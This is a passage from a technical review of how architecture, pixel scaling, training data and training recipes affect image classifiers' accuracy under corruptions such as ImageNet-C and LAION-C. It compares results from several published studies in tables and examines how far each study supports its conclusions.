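|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 47.8 | 45.2 | 53.6 | +5.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | +1.8 |
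| FGVC-Aircraft | 31.5 | 26.9 | 44.8 | +13.3 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 26.0 | 27.4 | 31.1 | +5.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 | +0.5 |

Average pooling is more accurate than max pooling under noise on every dataset, while the two differ by at most 1.6 points in clean accuracy. This is better evidence than the comparisons between downloaded checkpoints, because the networks share a training recipe and each result covers five runs. However, the gain varies a lot between datasets, and on Stanford Cars it is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is 1.5 points for max pooling and 2.0 for average pooling. ResNet-101-D gave similar results, with gains from 0.4 points on cars to 10.4 on aircraft.

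Nearest-neighbour pooling did worse than max pooling in eight of the ten comparisons across the two networks, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Its mean squared error is $\sigma^2$, so it should do better than max pooling when the noise-free values are similar and about equally well when one value stands out. Max pooling may preserve strong features that nearest-neighbour pooling discards, and the noise-error calculation doesn't include that benefit.

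Most of the benefit of average pooling came from using it in the stem. Using it in the later downsampling layers as well added only 1.4 points for ResNet-50-D and 0.1 points for ResNet-101-D, averaged over the five datasets. A standard ViT has no pooling layer in its stem, so this finding applies mainly to ResNets and similar networks.

### CLIP models and pixel scaling

Among the ViT-B/16 checkpoints compared at 224 pixels, all four supervised models rose in rank under noise, by 65 to 375 places, and all four CLIP models fell, by 74 to 158. Some of the accuracy gaps under noise are large. A supervised checkpoint trained with a newer version of the AugReg recipe has 85.1% clean and 74.5% noisy accuracy, while OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, has 85.3% and 67.1%.

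In other pairs, supervised training has no advantage. The older AugReg checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21k and a LAION-2B CLIP checkpoint both reach 71.2% under noise. Their rank differences are 140 places apart only because the CLIP model does better on clean images. The original supervised ViT reaches 60.9% under noise, less than any of the four CLIP models. Across ImageNet-C, Hesse and colleagues found no significant difference in relative corrupted accuracy between vision-language models and their standard counterparts.

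Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness of CLIP models to pixel scaling. If the scaling constants for a colour channel are a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, then with noise $\eta$ added to the pixels $x$, the network's input becomes

$$\frac{x+\eta-\mu}{s}=\frac{x-\mu}{s}+\frac{\eta}{s}$$

Supervised ViTs often divide every channel by $s=0.5$, a convention from the Inception networks. CLIP divides by values between 0.261 and 0.276, which enlarges the noise more. If a network's output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its scaled input, then pixel noise $\eta$ changes the output by at most $L\lVert\eta\rVert/s_{\min}$, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three channel values. For the same $L$, this bound is $0.5/0.261\approx1.91$ times as large with CLIP's values as with $s=0.5$.

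Requiring $L$ to be the same is a strong condition. Dividing by a smaller number increases the image's contrast and the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. During training, a network could cancel the change exactly by learning smaller weights in its first layer, which would lower $L$. The supporting simulation used random linear maps with $L$ fixed at 3, so it couldn't test whether trained networks compensate. Because 1.91 is a ratio of two worst-case bounds, it doesn't imply that noise changes a CLIP model's output 1.91 times as much on ordinary images.

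Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models on the five small datasets with three sets of constants. The third set, the usual ImageNet constants, has standard deviations of about 0.225. These are the accuracies on noisy Oxford-IIIT Pet test images, in percent.

| Pretrained model | Inception constants (0.5) | CLIP constants (about 0.27) | ImageNet constants (about 0.225) |
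|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 75.6 | 54.0 | 51.4 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP data | 78.5 | 62.3 | 52.8 |
| CLIP, OpenAI data | 77.3 | 70.2 | 58.4 |
| Masked autoencoder | 75.2 | 72.7 | 71.9 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 89.2 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 92.6 | 91.9 | 92.0 |

Replacing CLIP's constants with Inception's improved noisy accuracy for all six CLIP models on all five datasets, by 10.5 points on average. The LAION-2B model in the table gained 21.6 points under noise but only 2.3 points on clean images (from 90.5% to 92.8%), so most of its improvement is specific to noise. This is good evidence that pixel scaling matters when fine-tuning a CLIP model.

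It is weaker evidence that scaling explains the difference between CLIP and supervised models. The same change of constants improved the two supervised models by only 0.3 to 2.4 points across the five datasets. If enlarged noise were the main problem, they should have improved about as much as the CLIP models. On Pet, the CLIP models also remain well behind the supervised ones even when both use Inception constants. The masked autoencoder, which learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, isn't a CLIP model but has similarly low accuracy under noise.

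Some of the improvement may come from better fine-tuning. On FGVC-Aircraft, the new constants raised the LAION-2B model's accuracy from 38.5% to 55.0% on noisy images and from 58.4% to 68.9% on clean ones. Some runs were also unstable. With the Inception constants, one CLIP model's noisy accuracy on aircraft had a standard deviation of 21 points across runs.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the weights of OpenAI's CLIP model explain its weakness under noise. They replaced parts of the model with the corresponding parts of a supervised ViT and fine-tuned each resulting model on Pet. The best single replacement, a weight matrix in the last block, raised noisy accuracy from 58.4% to 63.8%. Replacing the stem lowered noisy accuracy to 35.4% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 51.3%. They conclude that CLIP's weights are not the main cause of its weakness. But parts of separately trained networks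 often don't work together, so this experiment can't rule the weights out. The paper also mislabels a result. Its table of replacements gives 70.2% as the result with Inception constants, while its main fine-tuning results give that figure for CLIP constants and 77.3% for Inception constants.

The other suspected cause was an extra normalization layer that CLIP models have before their first transformer block. But in ViTs trained on ImageNet with and without this layer, top-5 accuracy on noisy images was higher with it (76.1%) than without it (69.0%). The layer also complicates the scaling explanation, because it rescales each patch's features to a standard size, which should cancel much of any overall enlargement of the input. Changing the constants still alters the strength of the image features relative to the position information added before the layer, which could account for part of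 the effect.

### Other kinds of noise

The main experiments use only Gaussian noise. For two other kinds, Kim and colleagues give calculations in an appendix instead of new accuracy tests. Poisson noise, also called shot noise, comes from the random arrival of light, so its variance depends on brightness. In an area of roughly constant brightness $\bar{x}$, a filter's output noise has a variance of about

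$$\bar{x}\sum_t h_t^2$$

This sum equals the earlier noise gain, so averaging over a $k\times k$ area again makes the variance proportional to $1/k^2$. The approximation is less reliable at edges, where brightness changes across the area the filter covers.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels completely black or white. If each pixel changes with probability $q$, with black and white equally likely, averaging over a window reduces the random variation but leaves an average error of $q(0.5-\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the window's mean brightness before the noise. In a dark area with a brightness of 0.2, changing 10% of the pixels raises the average by 0.03, however large the window is. Max pooling is worse because a single white pixel can determine the window's output. Median pooling keeps the middle value, so in an area of constant brightness it recovers the correct brightness as long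 as fewer than half the pixels have changed.

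## Training data and training recipe as rival explanations

Newer architectures have usually been trained on larger datasets, with stronger augmentation and for longer than older ones. The vision transformer, for example, needed either very large pretraining sets or strong regularization to match ResNets on clean photographs. Published transformers therefore tend to have been trained with one or the other, while many published ResNets were trained with neither.

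This can create a difference between architectures in a model collection even if architecture has no effect. Suppose pretraining on a larger dataset raises relative corrupted accuracy by $g$ in every network, and that a share $p_T$ of the transformers and $p_C$ of the convolutional networks had such pretraining. The family averages will then differ by

$$g\,(p_T-p_C)$$

With a gain of 0.05 and hypothetical shares of 60% and 20%, the transformers would lead by 0.02. Hesse and colleagues' collection has this kind of imbalance, since a larger fraction of its newer transformers was trained on ImageNet-21k, while most of its convolutional networks were trained on ImageNet-1k. The same formula applies to any part of the training recipe. Such imbalances distort the comparison more when data and recipe have stronger effects on corruption error.

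### Matched comparisons of data and training method

The matched comparisons by Hesse and colleagues give estimates of several of these effects. The last row repeats their comparison of architectures for scale.

| Change | Networks per group | Clean accuracy | Relative corrupted accuracy | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, convolutional networks | 14 | 0.82 to 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.71 | +0.04 | 0.2 or more |
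| ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, transformers | 16 | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.75 | +0.06 | below 0.1 |
| Supervised to self-supervised, full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.73 | +0.06 | 0.2 or more |
| Supervised to self-supervised, new final layer only | 13 | 0.81 to 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.61 | −0.05 | 0.2 or more |
| Supervised to semi-supervised | 13 | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.58 to 0.45 | −0.13 | below 0.2 |
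| Supervised to vision-language | 24 | 0.81 to 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.2 or more |
| Convolutional networks to transformers | 46 | 0.81 to 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.69 | +0.07 | below 0.05 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helps both convolutional networks and transformers. Clean accuracy rises too, so the share of corrupted images classified correctly rises by roughly 5 points for convolutional networks and 7 for transformers. The result for convolutional networks is not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence against an effect. The 14 convolutional networks range from a MobileNetV3 to large ConvNeXts, and if the t-test ignored the pairing, differences between them could easily hide a consistent gain.

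The extra labelled images in ImageNet-21k are unlikely to account for the whole 0.07 gap between the families. Their benefit is 0.04 to 0.06, which would be slightly too small even if every transformer had the extra data and no convolutional network did. Hesse and colleagues also balanced the two families by kind of training.

Training data and recipe could matter much more when a researcher compares two single checkpoints. The original ViT-L/32, trained on ImageNet-1k, has a clean accuracy of 0.77 and a relative corrupted accuracy of 0.58. A ViT-L/32 pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the AugReg recipe has 0.82 and 0.75, so its accuracy on corrupted images is about 17 points higher. The two checkpoints have the same architecture, but they differ in recipe as well as data.

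The self-supervised networks first learned from images without labels. With full fine-tuning afterwards, they gain as much as the transformers gain from ImageNet-21k. But Hesse and colleagues suspect that larger pretraining sets are part of the reason, so this comparison doesn't separate the training method from the amount of data. It also seems to include one of the collapsed scores, since the ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO scores 0.07 after full fine-tuning, despite 78% clean accuracy. A more typical 0.5 would raise the average of the 25 networks to about 0.75. The low score also widens the spread, which may be why the gain of 0.06 missed even the loosest significance threshold.

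The row for networks with only a new final layer includes another DINO ResNet-50, which scores 0.03. Replacing that score with the 0.53 implied by Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements would shrink the loss from 0.05 to about 0.01. Collapsed scores also explain why semi-supervised training appears harmful, even though it raises the EfficientNets' average by 0.08.

The vision-language result is just as fragile. Four of the 24 models, the CLIP ResNet-101 and three small MobileCLIPs, score between 0.04 and 0.19, while the other 20 average about 0.69. Excluding those four would also mean excluding their supervised counterparts, so it isn't clear whether vision-language training raises or lowers the ratio. The vision-language models also label pictures by matching them to class names, without training on ImageNet labels, which lowers their clean accuracy by seven points. Even if their ratio equaled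 that of the supervised models, they would classify fewer corrupted images correctly.

Excluding the doubtful scores, most gains from data and training method are between 0.04 and 0.08, about the size of the architecture gap.

### The two surveys by Feuer and colleagues

In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) collected results for more than 200 models to find what the most robust ones had in common. They called a model robust if its clean accuracy was at least 75% and it kept at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted images. They scored natural shifts, such as drawings of an object, separately from artificial ones. For artificial shifts, they used ImageNet-C together with Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs to destroy their texture.

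The three models that passed on natural shifts were BASIC, ALIGN and CLIP with a ViT-L/14. All three learned to match images with text, had at least 400 million training examples and used a large image network. No model passed on artificial shifts, though BASIC's and ALIGN's developers had not published ImageNet-C results. CLIP's ViT-L/14 kept 94% of its clean accuracy on natural shifts but only 68% on artificial ones, where a supervised ViT-L/16 kept 71%.

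The recommendation to use vision-language pretraining therefore applies to natural shifts. Even for those shifts, results from three models that share all the recommended properties can't show which properties matter.

The same results include two CLIP models that OpenAI trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs, a ResNet-50 with 60% clean accuracy and a ViT-B/32 with 63%. On artificial shifts, the ResNet-50 keeps 40% of its accuracy and the ViT-B/32 keeps 57%. Hesse and colleagues found a similar gap on ImageNet-C alone, with ratios of 0.45 and 0.64. Differences in training data can't explain this gap, so it is fairly good evidence that the choice between an old ResNet and a ViT matters beyond the data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the two networks also differ in their stems and normalization.

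The 2023 study of over 650 models has no corruption results. Its four tests are ImageNetV2, sketches, artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers. Feuer and colleagues compared the ten best models in groups defined by dataset size, parameter count, training objective (labels or captions) and architecture. They warn that such studies "cannot carefully control" for confounding factors in architecture and algorithm, so they also trained more than 25 networks themselves.

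In those controlled runs, more data helped a great deal. A ResNet-50's average accuracy on the shifted images rose from 42% with about 120,000 training images to 66% with ten times as many. The choice of data also changed how the architectures compared:

| Training data | ResNet-50, shifted accuracy (%) | ViT-S/16, shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.2 million images of the 100 test classes | 65.5 | 46.4 |
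| ImageNet-1k | 50.5 | 47.4 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 53.8 | 54.3 |

The first two datasets are about the same size, yet the ResNet leads by 19 points with one and 3 with the other. After training on ImageNet-21k, the two networks are level. The networks in the lower rows may have had different recipes, so the data may not explain all of the change. Still, an architecture effect measured on one dataset can poorly predict the effect on another. The formula above leaves this out because it assumes a constant gain $g$.

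Feuer and colleagues also conclude that architecture strongly affects robustness when all other factors are controlled. As part of their evidence, they compare VGG-16, from 2014, with VOLO-D5, from 2021. Both were trained only on ImageNet-1k, but on sketches VGG-16 averages 25% and VOLO-D5 55%. The comparison rules out extra training data as the cause, but it does not control for the training recipe, which also changed a great deal in those seven years.

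### Forty-eight ways to train a ResNet-50

The best evidence on the recipe comes from the 48 ResNet-50 checkpoints in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. Grouping them by kind of training gives these ranges:

| Training | Checkpoints | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 recipe | 1 | 76.2 | 41.1 |
| Newer general-purpose recipes | 10 | 77.6–80.3 | 41.0–52.3 |
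| Special augmentation | 12 | 67.2–78.1 | 41.8–59.5 |
| Contrastive learning without labels | 6 | 68.9–75.3 | 37.8–44.3 |
| Stylized pictures | 3 | 60.2–76.7 | 39.8–46.9 |
| Random filters, left untrained | 1 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 15 | 54.5–75.8 | 28.8–42.1 |

The full spread is almost 31 points, but part of it comes from adversarially trained networks that also perform poorly on clean images. Among networks with almost equal clean accuracy, the spread is still about 20 points, from the DINO checkpoint to the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

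That 20-point difference exaggerates the problem for ordinary comparisons of architectures, because researchers designed DeepAugment and AugMix to improve robustness. The general-purpose recipes are a fairer guide. Nine of the ten raise ImageNet-C accuracy by 8 to 11 points over the original recipe, and the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy by 0.07 to 0.12. The tenth, the short recipe A3, brings no gain. So a newer recipe can improve a ResNet-50 by at least as much as the average gap between convolutional networks and transformers. If the RegNet-Ys in that comparison had plainer recipes than the transformers, the difference in recipes could account for much of the gap.

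Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to produce effects this large. One of the 15 "adversarial" checkpoints was trained with an attack strength of zero, which amounts to ordinary training. It gets 40.9% on ImageNet-C, almost the same as the original ResNet-50. The gains from the newer recipes are about 40 times as large as the difference between these two models, though this is only one comparison.

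Gavrikov and Keuper mainly asked whether a few measurable biases of a network, including shape bias and frequency bias, could predict how well it generalizes. They measured frequency bias by removing either the fine detail or the coarse structure from photographs and checking how much accuracy remained. They compared these measures with a robustness score that averages results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten further corruptions.

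Shape bias did not predict robustness across the 48 networks. The shorter-trained PixMix network and the OpticsAugment network have nearly the same shape bias (0.23 and 0.24), but their ImageNet-C accuracies are 51.9% and 42.9%. This weakens the idea that transformers resist corruption because they rely more on shape. If that were the reason, training that increases a ResNet's shape bias should also make it more robust.

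Networks that could classify some images from fine detail alone tended to be more robust, which is surprising because noise and blur mostly damage fine detail. Gavrikov and Keuper call this correlation slightly deceptive, because the benefit levels off or reverses beyond a small amount of this ability. There are also clear exceptions. For example, the original network and the one trained with NoisyMix have the same high-frequency score (0.01), but the NoisyMix network scores 13 points higher on ImageNet-C. Reliance on coarse structure had no meaningful correlation with robustness in the full set, but it had a moderate one when adversarially trained networks were excluded.

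A third measure, the width of the frequency band in which added noise most disrupts recognition, predicted robustness better. Networks with a narrower band were generally more robust, though there were again many outliers. None of these measures is reliable enough to serve as a proxy for the training recipe in a regression.

### Augmentation that resembles the test

Some training recipes do well on ImageNet-C because they train the network on images similar to the corrupted test images, which the benchmark's rules allow. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie as showing that augmentations meant to improve robustness worked only because they resembled the test corruptions.

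ImageNet-C-bar offers a way to check this, because its makers chose corruptions that look different from those of ImageNet-C. Gavrikov and Keuper list scores on both. These are the gains over the original ResNet-50, in percentage points:

| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | +9.7 | +6.5 |
| DeepAugment | +13.3 | +8.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | +18.4 | +11.6 |
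| PRIME | +14.2 | +9.3 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | +11.9 | +19.8 |
| A1 | +9.8 | +9.3 |
| torchvision's newer recipe | +8.9 | +10.0 |

For the first four methods, about two-thirds of the gain on ImageNet-C carries over to ImageNet-C-bar, so similarity to the test corruptions may explain the remaining third but not the whole gain. PixMix gains more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, possibly because the fractals and other patterned pictures it blends into training photographs happen to look more like the new corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix therefore beats PixMix by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C but loses to it by 8.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. The two general-purpose recipes gain about equally on both tests, so their benefit seems less tied to one set of corruptions.

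This matters when comparing architectures because general-purpose training recipes include some of the same operations. RandAugment, which is common in these recipes, randomly changes brightness and contrast, both of which are corruption types in ImageNet-C. The DINOv2 recipe for vision transformers includes colour changes and Gaussian blur. A network trained this way has an advantage over an older ResNet trained only with crops and mirror images, and the checkpoint's name may not identify the recipe.

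### Corruptions in web-scale training data

Networks trained on web images may have seen the test corruptions without anyone adding them. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C is therefore no longer an unfamiliar test for such networks. They searched LAION, a very large public collection of image-text pairs, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed images. They also found that the FID, a statistical distance between sets of image features, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their own benchmark, LAION-C.

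LAION-C applies six artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. They replace the picture with a mosaic of other images, shift strips of it sideways, redraw it in bent vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes or stickers, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Networks choose among 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat". Web-trained networks that lose little accuracy on ImageNet-C do much worse on LAION-C, and their scores vary more.

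Lower scores alone don't show that the distortions are unfamiliar, because Li and colleagues made the benchmark hard by design. They tuned the distortion strengths so that either people or a ViT-B would be reduced to guessing at the highest level. A mosaic also changes a picture's features more than mild blur does, so part of the difference in FID would exist regardless of what LAION contained. The examples from LAION are more direct evidence, but they don't show how common such pictures are or how much they help.

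A fine-tuning experiment suggests an upper limit on how much exposure to distorted images could help. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-H pretrained on LAION on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, with no change in architecture. Incidental exposure through web images is far less concentrated, so it probably helps much less.

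On 40 networks that all had at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings from the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. If there are no ties, this means that about 83% of all pairs of networks come out in the same order on both tests. Including weaker networks would probably raise the agreement. Some of the individual results are still awkward for anyone who ranks designs by ImageNet-C:

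| Network | Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | LAION, then ImageNet | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | LAION, then ImageNet | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION, then ImageNet | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, then ImageNet | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50, A1 recipe | ImageNet-1k | 81.2 | 19.9 |

The two largest networks, a transformer and a convolutional network, were both trained on LAION and have the same clean accuracy, and only 2.5 points separate them. The ViT-B/16 was not trained on LAION but does better than two networks of similar size that were, so web-scale data doesn't guarantee robustness to new distortions. The two ViT-Bs also differ in patch size and resolution, and these differences could also explain the gap between them.

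Exposure to corrupted web pictures doesn't make networks immune to ImageNet-C either. *Uniformity First* (2025) found that a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION was still vulnerable to ImageNet-C's corruptions, and that describing the corruption in the text prompt did not restore the lost accuracy. In Hesse and colleagues' results, a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on about two billion LAION pairs has a relative corrupted accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the original ViT-B/16, which was trained on ImageNet-1k alone. The supervised network had the advantage of training on the test's classes, but if exposure made ImageNet-C easy, the CLIP model should score higher than 0.62.

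The effect of exposure may depend on the corruption. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy visibly drops under Gaussian noise from severity 3 and under shot noise from severity 4. These were the only two corruptions with consistent drops across several image networks. Strong pixel noise may be rarer on the web than blur or compression, or it may destroy more information. If it is rarer, that is another possible reason, besides pixel scaling, why CLIP models did poorly under Gaussian noise in Kim and colleagues' study.

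Exposure to more images can even make a network more sensitive to image quality. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that JPEG settings are linked to image classes in ImageNet, because pictures of some subjects tend to come from similar sources. The link is weak, but stronger in ImageNet-21k (0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in ImageNet-1k (0.047). ConvNeXt, Swin and two kinds of ViT all retained more information about image processing and cameras after training on ImageNet-21k, and this information interfered more with recognizing objects.

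To test whether the link between class and compression was the cause, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet so that each class had its own typical JPEG setting, and trained ResNet-50s on versions with a weaker or stronger link. With a strong link, accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images recompressed in the same way, because the networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the class. In the comparisons above, ImageNet-21k may therefore have improved object recognition by enough to outweigh some added sensitivity to compression.

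Augmentation reduced sensitivity to traces of image processing. Removing operations from RandAugment usually made a ResNet-50 more sensitive, and adding Gaussian blur made it less sensitive. Colour changes, blur and grayscale conversion together had the largest effect. DINOv2, which is trained with all three, is among the least sensitive of the large pretrained models. Researchers comparing a collection of models could easily attribute that advantage to its vision transformer architecture instead of its augmentations.

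## What remains when all networks are trained the same way

Training recipes differ so much between published checkpoints that researchers can only partly correct for the differences afterward. A more direct check is to train many architectures with one recipe and then test them. Few groups have tried this on ImageNet because it takes so much computation. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) used about 20 years of GPU time for its benchmark, RobustART.

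### RobustART and its common recipe

Tang and colleagues trained 49 human-designed networks: 37 convolutional networks, ten transformers and two MLP-Mixers. Every network trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k with the same batch size, label smoothing (slightly softened training labels) and light augmentation (random crops, mirror images and colour changes). The main exception was the optimizer. Convolutional networks used SGD, but transformers and Mixers fail to train with it, so they used AdamW with a much smaller learning rate.

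Among networks of comparable size, convolutional networks did best on ImageNet-C, followed by transformers and then Mixers. Convolutional networks had the five highest scores, with ResNeXt-101 first. Most collections of published checkpoints show the opposite.

Clean accuracy explains much of the reversal. The next table compares three of the networks, plus a ViT-B/16 that Tang and colleagues trained with the DeiT recipe, which was made for transformers and adds much stronger augmentation. The last column uses the earlier rough line through AlexNet and ResNet-50.

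| Network | Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Ratio | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Common | 76.3 | 41.4 | 0.54 | −0.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Common | 66.7 | 30.0 | 0.45 | −0.3 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Common | 62.6 | 26.6 | 0.43 | +0.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | DeiT | 75.1 | 41.5 | 0.55 | +1.3 |

Tang and colleagues describe their ImageNet-C score as 1 − mCE, but the values are almost certainly plain accuracy. The ARES benchmark gives a ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy a 1 − mCE of only 23.3, while Gavrikov and Keuper measured a plain accuracy of 41.1% for the original ResNet-50.

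With the common recipe, all three networks are within about half a point of the line. ResNet-50 leads the ViT by 11 points on corrupted images, about what we would expect from its 10-point lead on clean images. So the ranking of these three networks mostly reflects how well each learns to classify clean images from a short recipe with little augmentation. The ViT matches the ResNet-50 when trained with the DeiT recipe, but the two networks are then trained with different recipes.

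Tang and colleagues also changed one part of the training recipe at a time and found that the same change could affect architectures very differently.

| Change to the common recipe | Network | ImageNet-C accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix augmentation | ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 44.3 |
| AugMix augmentation | Mixer-B/16 | 26.6 | 40.3 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 42.7 |
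| Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 30.0 | 50.2 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | ViT-B/16 | 30.0 | 40.5 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | MobileNetV3, largest version | 30.2 | 36.5 |

After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the ViT leads the ResNet by 7.5 points. Both networks still share their training data and augmentation, so this comparison is about as well controlled as the original one, but the ranking is reversed. Adversarial training also affected architectures differently, lowering the convolutional networks' ImageNet-C scores but slightly raising those of the ViTs and Mixers.

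Using the same recipe for every network removes differences in training, but the recipe may still suit some networks better than others. The family ranking is therefore hard to attribute to architecture alone.

### Size, depth and kernels in RobustART

Comparisons within a family are safer, since its members usually respond to a recipe in similar ways. In most families, larger networks did better on both clean and corrupted images, as in the published checkpoints. MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 didn't follow this pattern consistently. Tang and colleagues suspect that extra capacity can't make such lightweight networks more robust. But switching from SGD to AdamW raised the largest MobileNetV3's clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%, so SGD may simply have been a poor choice for that network.

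Swin was more robust to natural corruptions than ViT and DeiT. Tang and colleagues suggest its local attention and hierarchical layout make it behave more like a convolutional network. Among published checkpoints, though, Swin did worse than DeiT on corrupted images at similar or higher clean accuracy. A possible explanation for both results is that local attention makes a transformer easier to train with a plain recipe, and that DeiT catches up once it has the augmentation it needs. Swin-B has the fifth-highest clean accuracy in RobustART, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

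To study individual design factors, Tang and colleagues used neural architecture search, which generates and tests many designs automatically. They trained three supernets, large networks containing many smaller ones with shared weights. One supernet was based on MobileNetV3 and two on ResNet. To study size, they took 200 smaller networks from each. For each of four other factors, including depth, input size and kernel size, they took 50 more from each supernet while holding the remaining factors fixed. This gave 1,200 architectures.

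Larger subnetworks were more robust to natural corruptions. A deeper last stage, a smaller input and larger kernels improved adversarial robustness, but these individual factors had no clear effect on robustness to natural corruptions. Tang and colleagues say the effects of input size and kernel size on the latter are unclear.

This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that larger stem kernels help under Gaussian noise. Tang and colleagues added up kernel sizes over the whole network, and ImageNet-C averages over 15 corruptions, so an effect on noise could disappear in the average. Their result is a reason not to extend the stem finding to kernels in general. The 1,200 architectures provide less information than 1,200 separately trained networks would, because all those from one supernet share weights, and a weakness in one supernet's training would affect 400 of them.

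### Every architecture in a small search space

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested every architecture in NAS-Bench-201, a standard set of small convolutional networks. All of these networks have the same overall plan and repeat one small building block, called a cell. A cell has six connections, each of which can be a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a shortcut that passes its input on unchanged, or nothing. That allows

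$$5^6=15{,}625$$

cells. Many of them are equivalent, because a shortcut or a missing connection can make two different descriptions produce the same network. This leaves 6,466 distinct architectures.

Each architecture was trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100, for 200 epochs with the same recipe. The only augmentation was random cropping and mirroring, so no network had an advantage from training on images like the test corruptions. Jung and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the CIFAR counterparts of ImageNet-C, which have 15 corruption types at five severities. The tests produced almost a million accuracy scores.

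Complete enumeration removes several problems of a model collection. No one selected the architectures for their accuracy, so the set includes designs that nobody would publish. Design attributes also can't be collinear in the full list of 15,625 cells. Each operation appears on each connection in exactly 3,125 of them, whatever the other connections contain. Removing duplicates disturbs this balance somewhat. Finally, every cell has 24 neighbours that differ in just one connection, so there are

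$$\frac{15{,}625\times24}{2}=187{,}500$$

matched pairs before duplicates are removed. A collection of downloaded ImageNet models might contain a few dozen such pairs for an attribute.

Testing every architecture doesn't remove chance variation between training runs. Each architecture has only one set of weights per dataset, so a small difference between two neighbouring architectures could be random, although an average over thousands of pairs would be much more reliable. The shared training recipe may also suit some cells better than others, as in RobustART.

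Jung and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between architectures under each corruption. For most corruption types, the gap between the average and the best architecture grew as the corruption became more severe. Architecture can therefore matter a good deal even when training is the same. But the spread is hard to compare with differences between practical networks, because 729 of the 15,625 cells contain no convolution and some of the spread must come from designs that also perform poorly on clean images.

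Rankings on different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated. Jung and colleagues compared them at severity 3 on CIFAR-10-C and concluded that each design has its own pattern of weaknesses. This makes an average score much less informative. If accuracies on 15 corruptions were completely uncorrelated and varied equally, a network's average would have a correlation of only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{15}}\approx0.26$$

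with its accuracy on any one of them. An attribute that helped with noise and hurt with blur could appear to have no effect.

The ImageNet results are different. Among the 39 networks tested by Djolonga and colleagues, those that did well on one test tended to do well on most others. This may be partly because the networks differed greatly in size and training data, which probably affect all corruptions in the same direction. Minor differences can, however, reorder thousands of small networks if their accuracy is nearly equal.

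Results from these small networks may also not carry over to ImageNet for more basic reasons. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so a 3×3 kernel spans about 9% of the image's width, compared with about 1% for a 224-pixel image. The search space has no attention, layer normalization, large kernels or patches, and its overall depth and width are fixed. It can show how the arrangement of a few operations affects corruption error, but it doesn't vary most of the attributes that distinguish current ImageNet models.

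### ResNet-50 and small transformers under one recipe

Smaller experiments have tested particular claims from the collections. In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested whether transformers keep their advantage over a ResNet-50 trained with the same DeiT recipe. They also improved the ResNet by adding squeeze-and-excite layers, which summarize each channel over the whole image and then strengthen or weaken it, and by changing how it shrinks its feature maps.

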